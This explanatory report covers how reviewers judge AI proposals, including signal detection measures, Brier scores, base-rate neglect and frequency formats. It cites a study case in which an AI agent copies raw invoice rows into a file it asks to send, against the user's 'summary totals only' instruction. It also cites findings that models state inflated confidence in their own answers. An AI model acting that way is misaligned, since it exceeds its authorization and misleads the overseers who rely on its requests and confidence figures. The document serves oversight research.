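# How evidence presentation shapes human judgment of AI-proposed policy changes

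## What a reviewer decides and how accuracy is measured

In human review of AI output, an AI system prepares a proposal and a person, the reviewer, decides whether it goes ahead. Lawmakers have begun to require human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and step in when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. They also warn that poor design can leave people responsible for harm they have no real power to prevent.

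Reviewers seldom inspect everything behind a proposal. They look at a screen or document whose designer chose how much to show, whether to give a risk as a percentage or a count, and whether to put the AI's recommendation before or after the evidence. To find out whether such choices help reviewers approve sound proposals and reject faulty ones, researchers need experiments and a way to score decisions.

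### Rules, summaries and actions

Proposals come in three kinds. The first is a draft rule. A housing office might ask a model to write a rule under which applicants who miss two appointments lose their place on the waiting list, and an official then signs it or sends it back. The second is a summary used to make a decision. A caseworker who decides a claim from a one-page AI summary instead of the 200-page medical file has in effect approved the summary, even if nobody asked for a signature.

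The remaining kind is an action proposed by an AI agent, a program that uses software tools to carry out tasks for someone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent later requests permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent has copied raw invoice rows into the file.

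"Policy" here can mean a public rule, like the one about missed appointments, or, in software engineering, a set of instructions that governs a computer system, such as which accounts may open the payroll folder. The user's instruction "summary totals only" fits the software sense. Hossain and colleagues call it part of an authorization policy, which lists what the agent may use, whom it may send things to and which results the user forbids.

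### Four outcomes

A proposal is faulty if the reviewer should reject it by a standard fixed in advance, and sound otherwise. The reviewer either approves or rejects each proposal, so a decision has four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty proposal** | False approval ("miss") | Fault caught ("hit") |
| **Sound proposal** | Correct approval ("correct rejection") | Needless refusal ("false alarm") |

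The terms in quotation marks are the ones psychologists use, and "correct rejection" is easy to misread. It means that the observer rightly reported no signal, so for a reviewer looking for faults, it is an approval.

The false approval rate is the share of faulty proposals that reviewers approve, and the correct approval rate is the share of sound proposals they approve. Neither rate means much without the other, and Hossain and colleagues report both (as "unsafe" and "legitimate" approval rates) because a review screen could lower false approvals simply by making reviewers reject everything.

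Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. It combines the two rates, and the weight each one gets depends on the base rate, meaning how common faulty proposals are:

accuracy = base rate × (1 − false approval rate) + (1 − base rate) × correct approval rate

A reviewer who approves everything unread is therefore 50% accurate when half of all proposals are faulty, and 98% accurate when 2% are.

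### Telling discrimination from suspicion

In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that different radiologists sometimes read the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that part of the disagreement arose because some radiologists needed less evidence than others before they called an image abnormal. Two people can be equally good at telling normal images from abnormal ones and still disagree because they require different amounts of evidence. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates this ability from the amount of evidence a person requires.

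Suppose the reviewer scores every proposal by how suspicious it seems. The scores form two bell curves, one for sound proposals and one for faulty proposals, which score higher on average. The curves overlap because some sound proposals look odd and some faults look innocent. The reviewer picks a score, called the criterion, and rejects every proposal above it.

Nobody can observe these curves directly, but two observable shares are enough to work back to them. Let H be the share of faulty proposals that the reviewer rejects, and F the share of sound proposals that the reviewer rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

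d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell faulty changes from sound ones. The criterion, c, is measured from the point midway between the peaks. A positive c means the reviewer needs a lot of suspicion before rejecting a change, and a negative c means the reviewer rejects readily. Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning, so anyone comparing values of c across papers has to check which sign convention each one uses.

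Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses two imaginary people to show why percent correct can be a misleading measure of memory. Both try to recognise faces they have seen before. The first says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, while the second says "old" to 98% and 50%. With equal numbers of old and new faces, the first is correct 84% of the time and the second 74%. But d′ is 2.0 for both, so their memories are equally good, and the second person scores lower because they say "old" more readily.

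One hypothetical reviewer, A, rejects 45% of faulty proposals and 8% of sound ones. Another, B, rejects 80% of faulty proposals and 40% of sound ones. For A, z(H) is −0.13 and z(F) is −1.41, so d′ is 1.28. For B, z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.09.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| False approval rate | 55% | 20% |
| Correct approval rate | 92% | 60% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.28 | 1.09 |
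| Criterion (c) | 0.77 | −0.29 |
| Accuracy when half of proposals are faulty | 68.5% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy when 2% of proposals are faulty | 91.1% | 60.4% |

B catches far more faulty proposals than A but is slightly worse at telling faulty proposals from sound ones. If A rejected proposals as readily as B, turning down 40% of sound ones, A would catch about 85% of faulty ones, compared with B's 80%.

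B is slightly more accurate than A when half of the proposals are faulty but much less accurate when 2% are, even though neither reviewer has changed. Among 1,000 proposals of which 20 are faulty, A approves 11 faulty proposals and refuses about 78 sound ones, while B approves 4 faulty proposals and refuses 392 sound ones. Someone who approved all 1,000 unread would be more accurate than either. Replacing A with B prevents seven false approvals but adds about 314 needless refusals. That is worthwhile only if one false approval does more harm than about 45 needless refusals, which may be true for an agent that could delete a hospital's records but is hard to believe for one that files expense claims. Accuracy treats both errors as equally bad, so it cannot show whether the exchange is worthwhile, and neither can d′.

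The formulas also assume that both curves are normal distributions with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption "particularly suspect". If the spreads differ, d′ changes with the criterion even when the overlap between the curves stays the same. A and B have very different criteria, so the gap of 0.2 between them could come from unequal spreads. Researchers can't test the assumption with approve-or-reject decisions alone; they need graded answers, such as ratings of how sure the reviewer is that a proposal is faulty. The formulas also fail when a reviewer catches every fault or rejects no sound proposal, because z of 100% or 0% is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the total number of cases in each group before calculating the shares.

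Even so, H and F together are much more informative than H alone. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) show why in *Beyond detection rate*, using people who watch for rare signals and catch fewer of them over time. If their false alarms rise over the same period, they have become worse at telling signals from noise, but if false alarms fall, they have probably become more reluctant to respond, which would call for a different remedy.

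Measuring only the share of errors caught can hide an effect of presentation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. They varied only how each recommendation was presented, chiefly how detailed an account of the checking behind it was included. Together, the models caught between 99.3% and 100% of the errors at every level of detail, but the most susceptible model's refusals of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew longer. Chen and colleagues interpret this change as a shift in criterion. However, d′ is hard to estimate when the catch rate is so close to 100%, and some loss of discrimination may also have contributed.

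### Confidence, calibration and the Brier score

Many experiments also ask reviewers how sure they are. Calibration is how closely their stated confidence matches the share of their decisions that turn out right. A well-calibrated reviewer who is 80% sure of each of a hundred decisions gets about eighty of them right.

The usual score for such statements comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything but their honest estimate. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, which Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, sets out, it is the average squared gap between what people stated and what happened:

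Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of decisions, pᵢ is the reviewer's stated probability of being right on decision i, and yᵢ is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A reviewer who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original version added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern range.)

Suppose a reviewer makes ten decisions, is 90% sure of each and gets seven right. Each right decision adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the average is 0.25, the same as if the reviewer had said 50% every time. Claiming 70% confidence each time would have improved the score to 0.21.

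Hoessly warns that a low Brier score does not prove good calibration, and scores are hard to compare between groups with different base rates. If 2% of proposals are faulty, a reviewer who approves every proposal unread and states 90% confidence each time gets a Brier score of 0.026. That score looks excellent, but the stated confidence is eight points too low and the reviewer has not distinguished any faulty proposal from a sound one.

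### What does not measure accuracy

Confidence is informative only when compared with results. The reviewer who got seven out of ten answers right felt 90% sure, and a screen that only raised that confidence to 95% would not have improved the reviewer's judgment.

Researchers often measure trust instead of accuracy. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, found that some researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean that people agree with the AI when it is correct and disagree when it is not, while others use it to mean that people give higher trust ratings when the AI is correct. Ratings can rise without any decision changing, so the two definitions can rank the same pair of screens in opposite orders.

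Speed and ease are no better as measures of accuracy. Among the four approval screens that Hossain and colleagues compared, the one with the quickest decisions (a median of 16.3 seconds) and the lightest reported workload was also the least accurate. The most accurate screen was not the slowest, so slowness is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. Satisfaction has a further weakness as a measure, because reviewers often never learn which of their approvals were false and can be content with a screen that misleads them.

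All of these still matter, because if two screens produce equally good decisions, the faster and more pleasant one is better. Problems start when an organisation treats speed or pleasantness as the goal. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI output.

### Who decides what counts as faulty

All the measures so far, including the Brier score, require someone to know which proposals are faulty. This is fairly easy for the invoice file, because the user wrote "summary totals only" and a log of the agent's operations can show whether the file contains raw rows. Even here, some cases are hard to settle. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software returns "unknown" when the record of a file's origins is incomplete, and they offer no guarantee for ambiguous instructions.

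The accuracy of a summary is harder to measure. Anyone with the source document can check whether it supports what the summary says, but two competent caseworkers may disagree about whether an omission is a fault, because that depends on what the reader needed to know.

When a rule is contested, people disagree about the standard for judging it. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They find this straightforward when the error is an inaccuracy, but argue that when the error is unfairness, one must first choose a standard of fairness. The rule about missed appointments treats every applicant alike, but disabled applicants will probably lose their places under it more often than others. An official who thinks fairness means equal treatment may approve the rule, while one who looks at its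 effects may reject it. Until somebody chooses between these standards, there is no fact about which official decided wrongly, so H and F are undefined.

Outcomes only partly measure how well a reviewer decides. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, calls oversight effective when it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". That is a reasonable aim for a review system as a whole, but the outcome of a single decision also depends on luck. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast. If that was the sensible choice given the forecast, a dry day does not make it a mistake. Hullman and colleagues would score people against the best choice available from the information they had, and they add that participants must know how the researchers will score them. Otherwise one reviewer may assume that a false approval is a catastrophe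 and another that needless refusals are the main problem, and their criteria will differ for reasons unrelated to how the evidence is presented. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flawed human judgment, Hullman and colleagues found that only 10 had given participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition.

The umbrella argument does not fully apply when a study is testing the screen. If the agent's request does not mention that report.csv contains raw rows, a reviewer who approves it may have made the best choice available, but it is still a false approval and counts against the screen.

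Experimenters can plant a fault in a draft rule that nobody would defend, such as an income threshold that contradicts the statute the rule is meant to carry out. False approval rates are then well defined for faults of that kind, but they don't measure how well reviewers judge whether a rule is wise.

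## Why people neglect base rates when reading a warning or a confidence score

A reviewer may have help from an automated checker that inspects each proposal first and flags those that look suspicious. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are faulty, as before, and that the checker flags 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. A flagged proposal then has a 27% chance of being faulty, though many people would put the chance at 90% or 95%.

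### Bayes' theorem and the checker

Counting gives the answer directly. The checker flags 18 of the 20 faulty proposals and 49 of the 980 sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| **Not flagged** | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

So 18 of the 67 flagged proposals are faulty, or 27%, and 2 of the 933 unflagged ones, or 0.2%. Bayes' theorem reaches the same figure from the rates:

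P(fault | flag) = P(flag | fault) × P(fault) / [P(flag | fault) × P(fault) + P(flag | sound) × P(sound)]

= 0.90 × 0.02 / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 = 27%

The upright bar means "given", and a probability with a bar in it is a conditional probability. P(flag | fault), the chance of a flag given that the proposal is faulty, is 90%. The reviewer wants to know P(fault | flag), the chance that the proposal is faulty given a flag.

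The theorem is easier to use with odds. Before the checker runs, the odds that a proposal is faulty are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag is 18 times as common among faulty proposals as among sound ones (90% against 5%). Multiplying the odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives new odds of 18 to 49. If half of all proposals were faulty, the odds would start at 1 to 1, and the same flag would raise them to 18 to 1, a 95% chance of a fault.

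This checker works well, with a d′ of 2.9, more than twice that of reviewer A in the previous section. Nearly three in four of its flags are still false alarms because sound proposals are so common.

A reviewer who thinks a flagged proposal is 90% likely to be faulty will reject all 67 flagged proposals, including the 49 that are sound. Since 27% of them are actually faulty, rejecting them all is still the right policy if a false approval does more harm than about 2.7 needless refusals. But a reviewer who believes the 90% figure would reject them even if a false approval did only an eighth of the harm of a needless refusal. After a run of false alarms, the same reviewer may also decide that the checker is broken and start ignoring it. People can misjudge unflagged proposals too. Someone who hears that the checker misses 10% of faults may think that 10% of unflagged proposals are faulty, which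 is nearly fifty times the true share.

### The classic experiments

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave people five short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 descriptions of engineers and lawyers. They told 85 people that the 100 men were 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 the reverse. Everyone estimated the probability that each man belonged to one of the two professions. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on "engineer" should have been 5.44 times higher in the second group for every sketch, so if the first group rated a man 50% likely to be an engineer, the second should have rated him about 84% likely. The average estimates were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

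Without a sketch, the same people correctly answered 30% and 70%. One sketch was deliberately written to give no clue to the man's profession. It described "Dick" as 30, married, of high ability and liked by his colleagues. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups, so even a sketch with no useful information led people to neglect the base rate.

In the taxicab problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness to a hit-and-run says the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 Green and wrongly call 17 Green, so the chance that the cab was Green is 12 in 29, or 41%. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, found that the median answer was 80% and only about a tenth of people answered close to 41%. The typical answer still followed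 the witness's evidence when researchers presented that evidence first, or replaced the figures with phrases such as "most of the cabs". Reordering the facts on an approval screen is therefore unlikely to be enough to stop people neglecting base rates.

Medical training offers limited protection against base-rate neglect. In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 Harvard medical students, residents and attending physicians how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test has a false positive rate of 5% (NEJM, *"Numbers Traps" in Clinical Practice*). The answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill. This assumes that the test never misses a case, which the question didn't specify. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015)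 reports that 18% gave this answer and 45% said 95%. When other researchers repeated the question in 2014, 14 of 61 respondents got it right, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*.

Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, studied how physicians interpret mammograms. He supplied a base rate of 1% for breast cancer, a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 9.6%. According to the Association for Psychological Science, about 95 out of 100 physicians estimated the chance of cancer after a positive result at around 75%, when the correct figure is just under 8%.

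### Resemblance, reversal and relevance

Kahneman and Tversky explained this neglect by proposing that people judge probability by resemblance, which they called representativeness. They wrote a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly, unsociable student who made corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group, of 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The two rankings correlated at 0.97, while the likelihood ranking correlated at −0.65 with how common people thought the fields were. The graduate students relied on the sketch even though they expected predictions from the kind of personality test behind it to be right only 23% of the time.

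Resemblance to a stereotype can explain why a request to delete files alarms a reviewer even when nearly all such requests are harmless. It does not explain people's answers to the taxicab problem, because a witness statement does not resemble one.

Another possibility is that people reverse the conditional probability, reading the chance of a flag given a fault as the chance of a fault given a flag. *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences* (Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage, 2015) lists "inverse fallacy" and "conversion error" among the names for this mistake. If so, people should do better when they aren't given a detection rate to misread, and *Physician and nonphysician estimates of positive predictive value* supports that. Its respondents estimated the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram, for both diagnostic mammograms and mass screening, without seeing any accuracy figures.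 Among general practitioners, 88% gave the higher estimate for the diagnostic case, where cancer is more common, as did 46% of a comparison group of MBAs. But the practitioners' two estimates differed by only 27 percentage points on average, when the real difference was 55 or more. Reviewers who see "detects 90% of faults" beside a flag are likely to misread it as a 90% chance that there is a fault.

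Bar-Hillel proposed that people ignore the base rate because they think it is irrelevant. She kept the taxicab numbers but replaced the eyewitness with a victim who had heard an intercom, a device fitted in 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue ones. The arithmetic is identical, and reversing the conditional probability would again give 80%, but the median answer fell to 48%. She reasoned that the intercom figure looks like background statistics, as the share of Green cabs does, so people don't ignore one in favor of the other. She also made the base rate seem more relevant in a problem where one of two pump motors had caused 85% of past breakdowns and a test with 80% accuracy pointed to the other. The median answer there was 40%.

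Across seven stories with the same numbers, the medians varied from 38% to 75%, and 80% was still the most common answer. Bar-Hillel also inferred from people's estimates which facts they considered relevant, rather than asking them. Lyon and Slovic had collected more direct evidence in an earlier study, which she cites. They asked people to choose among reasoned statements, one of which correctly explained why both facts mattered, and half chose the statement that only the witness mattered.

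The published version, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), adds that information seems more relevant to people when it describes a smaller group that includes the case, or when it seems causally linked to the case. The statement "2% of all proposals are faulty" covers every proposal and suggests no cause, so it may seem less relevant to a reviewer than a flag on the proposal they are reading.

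### How far experience helps

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had exaggerated the fallacy. He concluded from the literature that people almost always use base rates to some extent, which varies with the task. Even the difference between 50% and 55% in the engineer and lawyer experiment was statistically significant. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, had already argued that this problem calls for Bayes' theorem only if people believe the sketches were drawn at random. Koehler also objected that base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous and unstable, so applying the theorem mechanically can be a mistake.

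In reply, *Physicians neglect base rates, and it matters* (1996) cited a study in which physicians ignored the base rate in a realistic case. Koehler is probably right that people seldom ignore base rates completely, but a reviewer who adjusts by five points when 34 are needed will still make bad decisions.

Koehler noted that people give base rates more weight when they have learned them from experience. But Christensen-Szalanski and Beach (1982), in *Experience and the base-rate fallacy*, found that people used the base rate if they had seen how it related to the diagnostic information, but not if they had seen only the base rate. The checker therefore needs to see flags together with their outcomes.

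*Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) reports the most detailed test, which used the taxicab numbers in a neutral setting. People made the same kind of estimate for 200 rounds and saw the true outcome after each one. Some had read the base rate and the signal's accuracy at the start, and others had only the feedback.

| Condition | Average estimate after 200 rounds (correct: 41%) |
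|---|---|
| Read the rates | 54% |
| Did not read the rates | 46% |
| Read the rates, and heard after round one if their answer was wrong | 43% |
| Read the rates, with a running summary table | 44% |
| Did not read the rates, with a running summary table | 41% |

People who had the information needed to solve the problem from the start ended up further from the correct answer than people who didn't. Esponda and colleagues attribute this to misplaced confidence in the first answer, which made people slower to revise it and less attentive to feedback. In a version that let people stop looking at results, half of those who had read the rates looked at 20 rounds or fewer, compared with 6% of the others.

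Experience at work has a weaker effect. Araujo, Chabris and Meyer (2025), in *The Effect of On-the-Job Experience on Base-Rate Neglect*, found that medical workers with more years of experience neglected base rates less, though the error remained common at every level. Non-medical workers showed no such improvement. A short course of examples may have no effect. *Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods*, a randomised trial with medical students, found that brief exposure to relevant cases was no better than a control condition.

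Reviewers of AI proposals can't easily learn this way, because they often never find out which of their approvals were mistaken. The most promising substitute is the summary table in Esponda and colleagues' experiment, because an organisation can use audits to compile a table of how many flags of a given kind were raised and how many of those were real faults. Such counts from a single population are called natural frequencies, and they have their own research literature.

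### Choosing the reference class

The answer from any such table can change greatly depending on which proposals are counted. Suppose the 1,000 proposals consist of 900 routine edits, 2 of them faulty, and 100 requests to share data, 18 of them faulty. The checker has the same detection and false alarm rates for both types.

| | Base rate | Flagged, faulty | Flagged, sound | Chance that a flagged proposal is faulty |
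|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 0.2% | 1.8 | 44.9 | 4% |
| Requests to share data | 18% | 16.2 | 4.1 | 80% |
| All proposals | 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The 27% figure is correct as an average, but it is far off for both kinds of proposal. A reviewer who relies on it will be too suspicious of flagged edits and not nearly suspicious enough of flagged data requests.

The screen should show the rate for this type of proposal, from this model, in this department, as long as there are enough past cases to estimate it. Often there are too few. If a department has sent twelve proposals and none was faulty, its true fault rate could still be as high as 22% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Bar-Hillel argues similarly that the share of Blue cabs in the quarter of town where the accident happened is better than the share in the whole city, but that the city's figure still matters if the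 local one is only an estimate. One compromise is to treat the overall rate as if it were 50 earlier proposals with one fault. Adding the department's twelve gives one fault in 62, or 1.6%. Her relevance account also suggests that people may give a narrow rate too much weight because it seems closer to the case, even when it is based on only a handful of proposals.

Past decisions are a poor source for the base rate. Reviewer A in the previous section rejected 9 of 20 faulty proposals and about 78 of 980 sound ones. The true base rate is 2%, but counting all of A's rejections would give 8.7%, and counting only the faults A caught would give 0.9%. An organisation has to audit a random sample that includes approved proposals and is drawn from the pool as it stood before the checker sorted it. The fault rate among flagged proposals already includes the effect of the flag, so multiplying by 18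 again would count the flag twice. When the supplier replaces the model, the old rate may no longer apply.

Experience with a skewed AI system can also mislead people. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people classify fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from an AI. When the AI's training data contained too many dengue cases, people became worse at judging when to rely on the AI, and the skew and their own base rate neglect reinforced each other.

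### What "95% confident" means

An AI model may attach a confidence figure to its proposal, such as "95% confident". Like the flag, this figure is evidence about one case, whereas a base rate comes from counting past cases with known outcomes. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 5% of such proposals are faulty, although it looks that way. It should change the reviewer's estimate only if the model gives 95% more often for sound proposals than for faulty ones. If the model gives 95% for every proposal, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the chance of a fault is still 2% for an average proposal and 27% for a flagged one.

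How well stated confidence predicts accuracy depends on the model and the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy overall, with overconfidence on some tasks, such as logical reasoning. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a confidence score mostly indicated which model had answered. On a hard multiple-choice test in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models that got 16% to 29% of questions right stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

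A confidence score calls for particular caution when a model is rating its own proposal. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers presented as their own with their confidence in answers presented as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's.

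An organisation can check how often a model's "95%" proposals are sound by auditing past proposals of the same type to which the same model gave that figure. If 930 of 1,000 were sound, the screen can show that count instead of the model's own number. However, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that 91.4% of the confidence figures from chat models without extended reasoning were multiples of five, so a single round number can cover proposals with quite different risks.

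## Percentages or frequencies: how number format changes judgment

Designers can give the chance that a flagged proposal is faulty as a percentage (27%) or as a count (18 of the last 67 flagged proposals were faulty). They can also give only the base rate and the checker's detection and false alarm rates, and leave the reviewer to work out the chance. Psychologists have compared such formats since the 1990s, mostly with puzzles about medical tests. Counts help people calculate the chance, though most people still get it wrong. The experiments with AI advice described below did not show that counts help people reject wrong advice.

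### How counts shorten the calculation

The checker from the previous section fits into a frequency tree, which splits one group of proposals into smaller groups:

```
1,000 proposals
├── 20 faulty
│   ├── 18 flagged
│   └── 2 not flagged
└── 980 sound
    ├── 49 flagged
    └── 931 not flagged
```

To find how likely a flagged proposal is to be faulty, a reviewer given counts needs only the two flagged groups: 18 / (18 + 49) = 27%. With percentages, the reviewer has to do two multiplications before the same division. The shorter calculation needs no separate step for the base rate because the counts already include it, with only 18 flagged proposals faulty because only 20 were faulty to begin with.

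Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, imagine a physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 patients. Ten had a disease, and 8 of those ten had a symptom, as did 95 of the 990 without the disease. To judge the chance that a new patient with the symptom has the disease, the physician needs to remember only the 8 and the 95, not the base rate.

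Natural frequencies are counts like these, which come from a single population and keep its proportions. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) point out in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* that "1 of 10" is a natural frequency only as part of a whole tree. Some other descriptions of the checker look similar but lead to a different calculation.

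| Format | Faulty proposals | Sound proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Single-event probability | A faulty proposal has a 90% chance of a flag | A sound proposal has a 5% chance of a flag |
| Relative frequency | The checker flags 90% of faulty proposals | The checker flags 5% of sound proposals |
| Normalized frequency | The checker flags 90 of every 100 faulty proposals | The checker flags 5 of every 100 sound proposals |
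| Natural frequency | The checker flagged 18 of the 20 faulty proposals | The checker flagged 49 of the 980 sound proposals |

Normalized frequencies are the most misleading of these. They rescale both groups to 100, which removes the base rate, but they still look like counts that a reviewer can add. A reviewer who adds them gets 90 / (90 + 5) = 95%, which would be correct only if half of all proposals were faulty. A supplier that tests its checker on 100 faulty and 100 sound proposals will probably report the results in this form.

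### How much counts help

In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's first experiment, 60 University of Salzburg students who did not know Bayes' theorem worked on 15 problems, including the taxicab and mammogram problems. Each problem came in four versions, which used either percentages or natural frequencies and gave either three figures (the base rate, detection rate and false alarm rate) or two. For the checker, the two figures would be the 67 of every 1,000 proposals that get a flag and the 18 of every 1,000 that are both flagged and faulty. An answer counted as correct only if it was right to the nearest percentage point and the student's written working showed a valid method.

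| Correct answers, all 15 problems | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Three figures | 16% | 46% |
| Two figures | 28% | 50% |

Counts produced far more correct answers than two-figure percentages, even though neither format requires multiplication. Saving steps is therefore not the whole benefit of counts. Dividing 18 by 67 may also be easier to think about than dividing 1.8% by 6.7%.

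A second experiment, with 15 students, compared single-event probabilities with relative frequencies. The students found 66 correct solutions with single-event probabilities and 60 with relative frequencies, so changing "a 90% chance" to "90% of proposals" is unlikely to help anyone calculate.

Natural frequencies also helped physicians. In an earlier experiment that Hoffrage and colleagues describe, 48 experienced physicians estimated the chance of colon cancer after a positive screening test. The correct answer was about 5%. One of the 24 physicians who received percentages came close to it, while 16 of the 24 who received natural frequencies got it right. Hoffrage and colleagues then gave medical students harder problems, with up to three tests, three possible results or three possible diseases. Natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers by an average of 37 percentage points,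 which is encouraging for reviewers who have to combine the results of several checkers.

*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 90 comparisons from 30 papers. In the version published in 2017, the average share of correct answers was 24% with natural frequencies (counts) and 4% with probabilities. The advantage of natural frequencies was smaller when both formats came with a picture or gave only two figures.

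A rise from 4% to 24% is large, but about three quarters of people still got the wrong answer. The Salzburg students also spent an average of 73 minutes on the first 15 problems, or nearly five minutes each, whereas reviewers using the quickest approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' comparison typically decided in about 16 seconds.

### Why most people still get it wrong

One reason is that many people turn the counts back into percentages. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, gave 180 university students one problem in percentages and another in natural frequencies (counts), and asked them to write down their calculations. Most of the students were training to teach mathematics. They calculated with probabilities in 49% of the problems given as counts, but switched to counts in only 18% of the problems given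 as percentages.

| Correct answers | Student calculated with counts | Student calculated with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in natural frequencies | 61% | 9% |
| Problem in percentages | 53% | 13% |

Weber and colleagues blame German schools, which teach students to solve such problems with probabilities. A well-practised method can keep people from noticing a simpler one (the Einstellung effect). Some students may also feel that counts are not proper mathematics. Because the students chose their own method, the table does not prove that the method caused the difference in results. Those who understood the problem better may have been the ones who chose counts. There is some evidence against this explanation, because students training to teach at academic secondary schools solved more of the problems than the rest (50% versus 21%) but used counts no more often.

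Wording also matters. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults. They reworded medical problems from earlier research without changing the numbers. One problem originally said that "12 of every 15 such women" would test positive. The new version named both groups in full and introduced the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women", which hints that the reader should add the two numbers.

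| Correct answers | Probabilities | Natural frequencies, old wording | Natural frequencies, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 3.4% | 1.0% | 11.2% |
| Experiment 4 | not tested | 1.5% | 27.6% |
| Experiment 7 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 13.4% |

With the old wording, participants in the first experiment did no better with counts than with probabilities. Participants in another experiment had trouble working out from the text which numbers to use. The arithmetic itself was probably not the obstacle, since 87% of them solved a separate arithmetic problem that Sirota and colleagues gave them. A clear text about the checker would read: "The checker flagged 18 of the 20 faulty proposals. In addition to those 18, it flagged 49 of the 980 sound proposals."

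Among 342 college students, natural frequencies helped mainly those who scored high on numeracy. Replacing percentages with counts may therefore do little for the reviewers who struggle most with percentages.

It is less clear how much it matters whether the question and the data use the same format. Several papers cited by Weber and colleagues, including *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, suggest that counts help less when the question asks for a percentage. But McDowell and Jacobs list matching formats among the conditions in which the advantage of counts was smaller. Few experiments have tested mismatches directly. Still, a reviewer who reads "18 of 67" and has to enter a percentage must do an extra calculation, which they could get wrong.

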